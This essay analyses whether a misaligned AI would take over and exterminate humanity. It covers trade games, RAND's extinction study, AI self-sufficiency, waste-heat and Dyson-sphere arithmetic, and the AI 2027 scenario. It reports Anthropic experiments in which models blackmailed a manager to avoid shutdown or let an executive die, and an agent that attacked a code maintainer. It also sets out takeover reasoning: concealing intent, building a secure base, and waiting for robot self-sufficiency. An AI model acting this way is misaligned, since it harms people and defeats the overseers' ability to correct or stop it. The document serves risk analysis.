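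Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, and a court could enforce a bargain that small. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks.

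The model leaves out discounting, or valuing gains less the later they come. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. With their numbers, though, this holds only if the AI is very patient. If it values each exchange 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and the AI would do better to attack at once. Trade is worth more than a surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. A small chance at each exchange that the partnership will end has the same effect as discounting.

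Salib and Goldstein note that peace also depends on neither side knowing when trade will end. If both knew which exchange would be the last, each would have a reason to attack then. Expecting that, each would prefer to attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the beginning. An AI that could predict when human work would become worthless to it might reason this way. Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side has to trust the other, because a side that expects an attack should itself attack.

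Some evidence from human history suggests that trade makes violence less likely. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less conflict between the two groups. But the two groups had similar abilities, and neither could have wiped out the other without risk to itself.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an arbitrarily powerful AI, which would lose very little by attacking and gain little from trade. They think an AI would have to be very powerful for this to be true, because it would need weapons that could kill people without damaging anything it wanted, and quickly enough that people couldn't destroy things out of spite. A superintelligence that had completed a takeover might well be that powerful.

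The game therefore better explains why an AI might try to take over than why it would kill everyone afterwards. In the table, locking humans out of every position of power is as successful an attack as killing them.

### Experiments with threatened models

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on how AI models respond when people threaten to replace them. The experiments tested 16 models from several developers, each working as an e-mail agent in a fictional company. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans.

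The Decoder describes one scenario in which the model learns from the company's data that a manager is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 wrote an e-mail threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown, although nobody had told it to do anything malicious.

Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved him. Anthropic reported that some behaviour in its extreme scenarios could have led to death.

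These rates don't measure how often a model would do such things in actual use. Anthropic called the set-up of the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". The blackmail scenario gave the model a damaging secret and left it few other ways to achieve its goal. Anthropic said it knew of no cases outside the laboratory at the time, in an account that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces as survey material.

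The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's view that the models may also have learned the behaviour from science fiction, in which AIs often rebel when people try to turn them off. If they were imitating these stories, the experiments are weaker evidence that any capable agent would conclude that it should attack a threat. But an imitated attack would still harm the manager, and future models will probably be trained on the same stories.

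Still, the conflict of goals is an important part of the experiment's design. According to Anthropic's summary, which Simon Willison quotes, models from every developer sometimes misbehaved when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. An AI might therefore harm someone who stood in the way of its goal, even if that person posed no danger to the AI.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models seem much less prone to blackmail in scenarios like these. But they are also good at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations on models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. The researchers were looking for serious failures, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

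They also describe a case from outside the laboratory, in which an autonomous agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

In that case and in the blackmail scenario, the agent was trying to influence one person over one decision. The rival-AI argument requires an AI to kill billions of people because some of them might build something dangerous years later. Anthropic's account raises the possibility that models might act against people who are not yet an imminent threat, but these scenarios did not test it.

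### Which courses need a threat motive

An AI could cause human extinction as a by-product of pursuing other goals, without seeing people as a threat. It could also exterminate them deliberately for another reason, as in Russell's example of a climate system that kills people only to reduce carbon dioxide. But if people have nothing the AI wants and it bears them no malice, it is hard to see why it would exterminate them unless it considered them a threat.

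An AI that saw humans as a threat would have reason not to wait for them to die out. If it feared a rival, waiting would give people time to build one. Even if all births stopped tomorrow, it would have to guard against people for about a century. If it could do that safely, it could probably continue, and it would no longer need them to die out.

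## What killing everyone would require and risk

In the comparison with guarding people, *K* combines the downsides to an AI of killing everyone. An AI that attacked too early would lose the people who keep its machines running. It might also fail to reach everyone, which would warn the survivors of the threat.

### An AI that still needs people

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, in a post for AI Impacts, points out that the AI wouldn't necessarily win in this scenario, because if everyone in a society like ours dropped dead, the AI probably wouldn't survive either.

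Heninger first points out that data centres draw power from a grid, and that people run the power stations and make and install replacement parts. GPUs, the processors that most AI systems run on, also need replacing after about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever created. Each step depends on a few organisations in different parts of the world. Much of what their engineers know is not written down. They learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

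Heninger argues that a superintelligence couldn't be confident of working all this out for itself until it had tried, so an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still can't make a chip. If the AI had to master 1,000 different jobs and had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

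The AI could first practise skills such as making semiconductors or running its own power grid, but Heninger thinks humans would notice this much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could instead enslave or persuade the people who have these skills until it had learned them. He expects this to be harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because there are many of these people and they live all over the world.

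The last objection Heninger considers is that the AI might not care about its own survival. Such an AI probably has no long-term goals, so there is also less reason to expect it to seek power or kill anyone. But he accepts that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar.

One commenter complains that Heninger makes no effort to solve these problems from the AI's perspective, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". Some are easy to think of. The AI may need far fewer chips than exist to keep thinking. If each chip works for five years, and the AI used a tenth of them at a time and stored the rest well, the supply would last fifty years. With no human customers left, it would also need only a small part of today's electricity. And it wouldn't have to get all 1,000 jobs right on the first attempt, because it would have decades to learn from its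 mistakes.

This criticism seems right, and it means that killing everyone, which had looked like certain suicide for the AI, would be a risk it might accept if it expected humans to shut it down soon. But every one of these measures needs robots to do physical work, such as carrying spare chips and repairing the power supply. Without robots, even an AI with an excellent plan could stop running the first time a transformer blew.

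### How close AI is to running its own industry

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could do without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems that run factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and need no human labour, physical or mental, to keep growing in number. If a plague killed every human, these systems would maintain themselves and expand. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers this plausible within five to ten years of January 2026.

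*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that surgical robots can be gentler and more precise than human hands, and gives the example of one that can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. But a person controls that robot. A self-sufficient AI would need to control robots as skilfully itself, in thousands of different jobs, and to build them in huge numbers. Chip factories are also only partly automated. Machines already carry the silicon wafers from one step to the next, but technicians and engineers maintain the equipment and fix production problems.

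People may well close this gap themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AIs could design robots and manage the human workers who build them. The robots could then extract materials, assemble more robots, and build power plants and chip factories. Companies want automated factories because they are profitable, so an AI could learn to run most of its supply chain with its owners' encouragement. This weakens Heninger's point about detection, because he imagines a rehearsal that the AI would have to hide.

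An AI that killed everyone would need a fully automated supply chain, though. If people still did 1% of the essential work, everything would eventually stop without them. No company has a commercial reason to check that its suppliers would keep operating if everyone died.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a sceptic who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself. The sceptic reasons that if such an AI brought down civilisation, it would die out and some humans would survive. Even if the sceptic is right about the order of events, this may not be very comforting, because a superintelligence might be patient enough to wait until robots could sustain it. It might also shorten the wait by designing chips that are easier to make.

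### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A self-sufficient AI would still have to reach everyone to exterminate humanity. In May 2025, three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether an AI could do so. Their hypothesis, Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it, counting only the death of every human as extinction. They asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

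They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

The researchers think some people would survive a nuclear war even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the explosions would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. They also concluded that safeguards in the command systems currently prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the report says this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

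Other experts are less sure that humanity would survive a nuclear war. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* examined 17 threats and judged that only two, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, had "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission argued that famine would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. But a famine can affect every region and still leave survivors in each, so this argument doesn't refute RAND's narrower finding.

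The researchers considered disease a more plausible threat. They couldn't determine whether extinction was likely, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their report as saying they "cannot rule out the possibility". Their main doubt was about communities that would isolate themselves, because the AI would have to find a way to reach them.

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave one person in 10,000 alive, or more than 800,000 people. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995% of eight billion people to leave only 4,000 alive.

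Still, even 800,000 survivors might be in trouble if they were scattered. If chance alone decided who lived, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none. The species would have a better chance if the disease missed whole communities. The RAND researchers also warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so extinction could follow even if enough people survived the first.

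Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and the researchers concluded that industry could produce enough of them to leave no habitable place on Earth. They call this a "true extinction threat", though they admit it's unclear what an AI would contribute. Only nuclear war clearly failed the test, so the results are much less reassuring than the hypothesis.

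### Four things the AI would need

The RAND researchers concluded that an AI would fail to exterminate humanity unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they would help it and not notice what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

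Heninger's point that an AI would need to operate without people also applies to a pandemic, because the workers who maintain the AI's infrastructure would fall ill along with everyone else. The Sociable quotes the report's judgement that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then stop working before it could reach the communities that had isolated themselves, so it might be able to kill most people but not everyone.

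These requirements make extermination look very hard for an AI that has to work in secret among people who could stop it. They are much less of an obstacle after a takeover, because the AI would then control the physical systems and have little need to deceive anyone. If it also ran its own industry, the only requirement left would be the objective of killing everyone, and RAND didn't try to estimate how likely an AI is to have that.

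### Whether it could happen by accident

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An accidental outbreak of disease might kill billions, but nothing would seek out the people who had hidden from it. The researchers argue that anyone making enough greenhouse gas to threaten extinction would have to hide the work from human observers, which implies a purpose.

That second argument assumes that the observers could do something about it. After a takeover, an AI would have nobody to hide from. It might release the gases for some unrelated reason, without caring whether anyone survived, and kill people as a side effect. RAND also did not examine an AI economy that simply grew until people had nowhere left to live. The conclusion about accidents is convincing for the three scenarios while humans are still in control, but it doesn't rule out extinction as a by-product of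 an AI's activities after a takeover.

### Replies to RAND

Critics who study existential risk object, first, that an advanced AI wouldn't have to limit itself to three dangers people already worry about. The RAND team had to predict the plans of something much cleverer than its members, which is a reason to be less confident in their conclusion. It's hard to say how much less, because a method nobody has thought of would still have to reach isolated people and leave the AI working, and we can't judge how difficult a method is without knowing what it is. The RAND team acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone.

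The critics also argue that an AI could take control by killing very few people. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI might need even less violence if it could persuade people or pay them to help.

This is a good point about takeover, but it doesn't show that extermination is easy. The Dutch surrendered because they expected most of their people to live. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to give in, so the AI would have to keep that intention secret until they could no longer resist.

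The critics' most serious point is that an AI in control would not need to hurry. Much of the difficulty RAND describes arises because the AI must finish before people stop it or its power fails. An AI with no opponents and its own power stations could try one method and, if anyone survived, try another a century later.

Humanity could lose control of AI long before any extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post by the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. These are one person's guesses, but if he is right, humanity would survive for at least five years after losing control.

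### The cost of a failed attempt

Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that companies can currently shut off an AI that goes rogue, though some experts fear that future systems will resist. An AI that tried to kill everyone and failed could lose much more than one data centre. Rival governments would have a common enemy and might shut down every similar system, including those uninvolved in the attack. AIs with other goals might side with the governments. The fighting could also wreck the power stations and chip factories that the AI had planned to take over.

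Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares AIs that want to defeat humanity to a population that wants to overthrow its government but mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning. If the AIs' intentions became obvious too soon, humans could attack the few areas where most of the servers are, so the AIs would want a secure base first. Once the base was strong enough, humans might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

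*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that any AI that wants to rule a world without humans needs an industry that robots can run alone, and that people would notice a conventional one being built and attack it before it was finished. Trying to build one would therefore make the AI easier to find. The AI could avoid this risk if people were building the robots anyway.

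People might also miss the warning. Cold Takes describes a hypothetical scenario in which AIs cause trouble in scattered incidents but people keep using them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments have no common framework for responding to such risks and no consensus on the best warning signs. An open attempt at extermination would be hard to misread, but the AI might face few consequences for preparing one, even if somebody noticed.

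Suppose that an AI already controls nearly everything and would save a share *s* of its resources by killing everyone. If it has a chance *f* of losing everything in the attempt, it gains on average only if *f* is smaller than *s*. Christiano estimates that guarding people would take at most about a billionth of the AI's resources. If killing everyone saved only that much, even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be too high.

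The same reasoning is much less comforting before a takeover. If an AI thinks humans have a 20% chance of shutting it down, an attack with a 10% chance of failure may look safer. After a takeover, *f* might be tiny too.

### What changes when the AI has its own industry

| Cost | While people run its industry | Once it can run everything itself |
|---|---|---|
| Losing human workers | Power fails and worn-out chips have no replacements | Production continues |
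| Reaching everyone | The AI may stop working before it finishes | It can keep searching with its own machines |
| A failed attempt | People can cut its power or bomb its data centres | It can repair the damage and try again |

An AI's vulnerability to attack and its dependence on human labor may not end at the same time. A well-defended base might protect an AI from attack while it still relied on people to make its chips. Nobody could remove such an AI, but it would still need a large part of humanity, including the farmers and doctors who keep its engineers alive. It would stop needing people only when robots could do every essential job, and the last of those jobs to be automated may be an obscure one.

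So a takeover could come well before the AI could kill everyone and still keep itself running. The length of that interval matters to anyone worried about extermination, and Cotra's milestone is a better guide to it than a measure of the AI's intelligence.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

Most people depend on supplies of food, water and power that they share with millions of others, so one catastrophe can affect a great many of them. The last survivors would be people in remote places who did not depend on these supplies. An AI would have to find each group separately, and it could never be completely sure that it had found them all. Each further death would therefore tend to take more effort than the one before.

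The AI would also gain less from each further death. A few thousand people with hand tools could not shut down a superintelligence and would use almost nothing it wanted. If 5,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, which is fast for people without modern medicine, they would need about 1,200 years to reach a billion. The AI could check on them from time to time. It might also expect them to die out, since RAND thinks such a population would be vulnerable.

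An AI might therefore leave the last few thousand people alone, unless it hated them or would not tolerate even a tiny risk from their descendants. If it did leave them alone, the greatest danger to them would be something that made the whole planet uninhabitable, which would kill them even if the AI never found them or wanted them dead.

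## Extinction as a by-product of industrial growth

An AI could make the planet uninhabitable just by building too much on it. Factories give off heat and take up land, and enough of them would leave people without food or a climate they could survive. RAND's doubts about accidental extinction did not cover this case.

The argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone in this way has three premises:

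1. The AI wants more energy and materials than it already has.
2. It gets them on Earth, or near enough to affect life here.
3. Nothing makes it stop before people die.

The argument requires a great deal of industry, and some arithmetic shows roughly how much.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about 6,000 times the 2 × 10¹³ watts humanity uses. Industry would therefore have to grow 600-fold to add 10% to the heat the planet must get rid of, and 6,000-fold to double it.

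Growing 600-fold takes 9.2 doublings, and growing 6,000-fold takes 12.6. At 2% growth a year, humanity would need about 320 years for the first and 440 for the second. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 of how superintelligence might arrive, imagines a robot economy that could double in about a year. At that rate, an industry that began at today's size would grow 600-fold, enough to add 10%, in about nine years, and 6,000-fold, enough to add 100%, in less than thirteen.

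A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. If the heat it must shed rises by 10%, its temperature therefore rises by a factor of 1.1^¼, or about 1.024. The Earth's surface averages about 288 degrees above absolute zero, or 15°C.

| Industrial heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Average surface temperature |
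|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 times | 9.2 | About 22°C, a rise of 7°C |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 12.6 | About 70°C, a rise of 54°C |

These temperatures are probably too low. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre on top of the 240 that the Earth absorbs. The fourth-root law gives a rise of 1.2°C, but climate scientists expect about 3°C, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If the same multiplier applied here, a 10% increase in heat would warm the Earth by about 17°C.

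The oceans would slow the warming. With 10% extra heat, the top 100 metres of water would warm by about 2°C in the first year, so people would have years to move towards the poles, and many might live there. With 100% extra heat, I expect nobody would survive for long outside a cooled shelter. Redwood Research mentions boiling oceans as one way industry could kill everyone, but 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts would take about a thousand years to boil them away, and people would die long before that.

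The calculation applies to energy from nuclear reactors, fossil fuels or satellites that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But only about 180 watts of sunlight reach the average square metre of ground, so panels that turned a fifth of it into electricity would cover all the land on Earth after only eight doublings. An AI that relied on them would take over the world's farmland before it overheated the planet.

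An AI would have its own reasons to keep the Earth cool, since hot machines wear out sooner and cost more to run. But processors can work at temperatures that would kill a person, so these reasons would not make it stop expanding its industry before the Earth became too hot for humans.

### Sunlight

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that a climate wrecked by rapid industrialisation is a more plausible danger than Soares's example of an AI that encloses the Sun. Enclosing the Sun would take longer, but it could kill people even if the AI had moved all its factories into space.

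The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI could collect the rest by surrounding the Sun with satellites, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. It wouldn't need the Earth's rock, because Mercury alone contains enough material for a shell 1.4 millimetres thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

Unless the AI left a gap between the satellites, the Earth would go dark. Soares expects it to freeze, but whether it would depends on where the satellites send their heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared, which crops can't use. Most people would starve once the world's food stocks ran out. If the satellites radiated their heat away from the Earth, the air over land would at first cool by about 2°C a day and reach freezing point in roughly a week.

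The AI would give up very little by leaving the Earth its sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking for that sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give the money away, but that gives him no reason to do so.

Yudkowsky's figure is also a minimum, because it counts only the light that hits the Earth. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth, a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need a hole about 850,000 kilometres across. That hole would let out about one part in 75,000 of the Sun's light, nearly all of which would miss the Earth. The AI could catch the stray light farther out, or close the hole and light the Earth with mirrors, so the amount of light it lost would depend on how much effort it made to reduce the loss.

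### The energy in living things

Soares also suggests that an AI might burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day, though he has not checked the figure for years.

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly 80% of it in plants. Burning dry plant matter releases about 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon. If other organisms released about as much, burning the whole biosphere would yield about 2.2 × 10²² joules. The Earth absorbs that much energy from sunlight in about two days.

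The biosphere holds about 150 million joules per square metre of land. A square metre of ground receives about 16 million joules of sunlight a day, so Soares's figure is about right for land. It is several times too high for the planet as a whole, because the oceans contain little living matter.

The value of this energy depends on how much the AI already uses. The energy would run today's human economy for about 35 years, but the Sun gives off as much in 60 millionths of a second. An AI that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth would gain at most a two-day head start. Soares argues that even a small speed-up might let the AI's probes reach a few extra galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. Christiano replies that this speed-up is negligible compared with the time an AI could save by not keeping the Earth livable.

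Human bodies contain about a ten-thousandth of the biosphere's carbon, and burning it would release about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in 20 seconds. If an AI burned the whole biosphere for energy, people would die mainly because it had burned their food.

### Why "there is more elsewhere" is not an answer

Space has far more resources than Earth, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI can take both. It would use each forest or field if the gain exceeded the effort.

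An AI deciding whether to use machines on Earth would have to consider what they could achieve elsewhere. One commenter on Soares's essay points out that an AI will have only so many machines at any one time, and that burning the living things in Antarctica might not be worth the effort. While machines are scarce, abundant resources elsewhere can protect the Earth. If a machine could copy itself within a year on Mercury, using it to clear poor scrub on Earth for that year would leave the AI with one fewer machine.

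Another commenter replies that the AI could build enough machines to spare some for the scrub, and that machines already on Earth would not have to travel far. It could also burn the plants for a quick gain, then put solar panels on the bare ground for a lasting one. So a rich supply elsewhere may delay the harvest of the Earth, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to cancel it.

### Whether the growth would happen here

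Not every AI would want endless growth. One that wanted to run a single laboratory for a thousand years would need power, spare parts, and protection from rivals and asteroids, all of which might fit in a small country. Redwood Research notes that some AIs might not care about fast expansion, or might dislike change. Such restraint would protect humans less if there were several AIs, because one that wanted to expand would do so unless the others agreed to stop it or fought it.

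The AIs in *AI 2027* want to expand. In training, they come to value things like knowledge and influence for their own sake. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, that he and his co-authors gave these particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict. Many other goals would also favour growth, so an expansionist AI is more likely than that, but nobody knows how much more likely.

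An AI that did want to grow might prefer to do it in space. A solar panel in space near the Earth receives about seven and a half times as much sunlight as the average panel on the ground. If a square metre of panel weighs 10 kilograms, lifting it out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 630 million joules. The panel would generate that much more electricity than one on the ground in about a month, or in ten months if launches wasted nine-tenths of their energy. An AI with cheap rockets would therefore have a good reason to leave fairly early.

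The AI would have to start on Earth, though, because the mines, factories and chip plants are here. How much it built before leaving would depend on what it had to take along. If a small shipment of robots could make everything they needed from Mercury's rock, including chips, the AI could leave after its industry had doubled only a few times. If the chips still had to come from Earth, industry here would have to grow along with industry in space.

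Commenters on Soares's essay disagree about whether an AI would have reason to use the Earth for material. One thinks Mercury would provide enough and that tearing up the Earth's infrastructure might be unwise. Another answers that more material would let the AI launch more probes at the start and so expand faster. Both could be right at different times, since the AI might value working factories on Earth for the first few years and want their raw materials later. Taking the whole planet apart would require about a week of the Sun's total energy output, which is a lot for an AI with a few power stations but very little for one that has enclosed the Sun.

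The third premise, that nothing makes the AI stop, is the weakest. An AI that cared slightly about people, or had something to gain by keeping them alive, could limit the heat, leave them some land or build them shelters. How likely this is depends partly on how many resources it would take.

### Clearing people off the land

Heat and darkness from industrial growth would kill people wherever they lived, without the AI ever having to make a decision about them. An AI that wanted the land under a city would have to decide whether to build around the inhabitants, move them or kill them. Killing them to free the land is clearance, and it is deliberate even if the AI bears them no ill will.

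*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI clears humanity away to make room for industry. The United States and China keep competing despite warnings that their AIs are misaligned. The AIs secretly make a deal and merge into a single system, which builds factories in special economic zones with few regulations. By early 2030, the factories have filled these zones and large parts of the ocean.

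For about three months the AI builds around people, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. It then decides people are too much of an obstacle, kills almost all of them and hunts down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. Data centres and laboratories later cover the surface of the Earth.

By then nobody in the story can threaten the AI, which has captured governments and the media so thoroughly that it easily gets permission to expand. It kills people because they are in the way, and would have had no reason to follow them if they had all moved to the Moon.

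Clearing people off land would lead to extinction only if the AI wanted all the land or didn't bother to leave people any. Eight billion people living at 10,000 per square kilometre, a density that many large cities exceed, would fit on about 0.5% of the world's land. They would also need food, but moving them there would still free almost all the remaining land. The AI would gain very little more by killing them, so if it had even a slight reason to spare them, it would probably move them instead.

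Lifland makes a similar point about his own scenario. He now puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. He thinks such an AI could keep people alive, perhaps by moving them to Antarctica, and would only have to build its industry a bit more slowly. If Earth averaged 70°C, Antarctica would probably be too hot for people, so the AI would also have to cool it. The authors therefore regard the scenario's ending as a plausible but not nearly certain outcome of a takeover.

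They have also revised their dates. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, and expected AI to match human abilities between 2029 and 2032. They then shortened their forecasts because of faster progress. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

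### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that kept people alive would lose some time and leave them some resources.

The faster an AI's industry can grow, the less time the AI would lose by keeping the Earth livable. Suppose doing so left it with only a hundredth of the machines it would otherwise have had when it moved into space. It could catch up with 6.6 extra doublings, which would take about seven weeks if its industry doubled every week, nearly seven months if it doubled every month, and nearly seven years if it doubled every year.

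Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that people who expect extremely fast growth should put it at hours or days. Redwood Research thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Both think a delay that short would lose the AI only a minute share of what it could eventually reach by spreading through the universe, and Redwood puts that share at well under a billionth. Christiano estimates the AI's total gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and compares a trillionth to $100 a year for all of humanity.

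Delay would matter more to an impatient AI. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its plans by about 0.4%, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Redwood points out that such an AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and be more willing to make a deal with humans.

How much an AI would give up by leaving the Earth intact depends on how far it expects to spread. The Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets, so an AI confined to that part of the solar system would give up a great deal. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that could reach them would lose very little by sparing one planet. Estimates as low as a billionth therefore assume that the AI can travel between the stars and values the resources there.

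An AI could also keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Housing eight billion people in shelters and growing their food under lamps might take 20,000 watts per person, about eight times what the average person uses today. The total would be 4 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, or roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts.

Keeping people only as software might take even fewer resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and if computers could run a mind as efficiently, eight billion minds would need about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output. Nobody knows how to copy a mind into software or whether computers could be that efficient.

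| What the AI keeps | Power, as a share of the Sun's output | Redwood's rough estimate of the total cost, as a share of everything the AI could reach |
|---|---|---|
| A livable Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Probably less than a billionth |
| People in shelters | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | Less than for a livable Earth |
| People only as software | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | About a trillionth, possibly less |

The shelters would have to be ready before the Earth became unlivable, and building them for eight billion people would be an enormous job for an AI that had only just taken over. Saving a few thousand would be much easier and would still prevent extinction. Redwood guesses that industrial growth after a takeover has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people and about a 15% chance of killing everyone, which leaves room for such partial rescues.

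An AI that cared only slightly about people might preserve them in whatever way used the fewest resources, and many of them would not regard that as survival. Redwood counts copying someone's mind and destroying the body as death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. The brain scans in *AI 2027* are even further from survival because they are stored without being run. Storing a scan uses almost no power, but the person experiences nothing unless the AI later decides to revive them.

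## Reasons to keep humans alive

If keeping humanity alive would use a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI would gain only that billionth from a world without humans. It could gain this early by killing everyone, or gain at most the same amount later by waiting for humanity to die out. Any reason to keep people alive that mattered more to the AI than a billionth of its resources would therefore outweigh the gain from either.

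An AI would spare humans if it valued their survival more than what it had to give up to keep them alive. Suppose that sparing them meant giving up a billionth of everything the AI could obtain. The AI would still keep people alive if it cared a hundred million times more about everything else, but not if it cared ten billion times more. An AI that disliked people would prefer a world without them, even if it gave up nothing by sparing them.

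### The dispute over slight care

Christiano puts *c* between a billionth and a trillionth, so his case depends on whether AIs would have even slight preferences about people. He uses "kindness" to mean only giving some weight to what weaker creatures want. He estimates that humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting weak creatures. This seems right, since a millionth of the world's income is roughly $100 million a year, and large animal charities raise more than that. An AI could be a thousand times less kind than humans and still devote a billionth of its resources to keeping people alive.

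Christiano also doesn't think human kindness was a rare accident. He argues that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely some of them are to favour people, and that training would be unlikely to remove a preference so weak that it almost never affected the AI's behaviour. He can imagine putting the chance that an AI cares a little about people as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) responds to hopes like this by arguing that an AI wouldn't spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. He extends his comparison with Bernard Arnault. Even if Arnault spent his entire $170 billion on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible purchases. Yudkowsky also notes that 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth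 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, would keep every human body running, so an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them.

This is a good reply to people who expect an AI to spare the Earth because the solar system is so large. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, who never claimed that an AI would spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. Keeping people alive would also not be an arbitrary use of resources for an AI that learned from their writing and was trained to please them.

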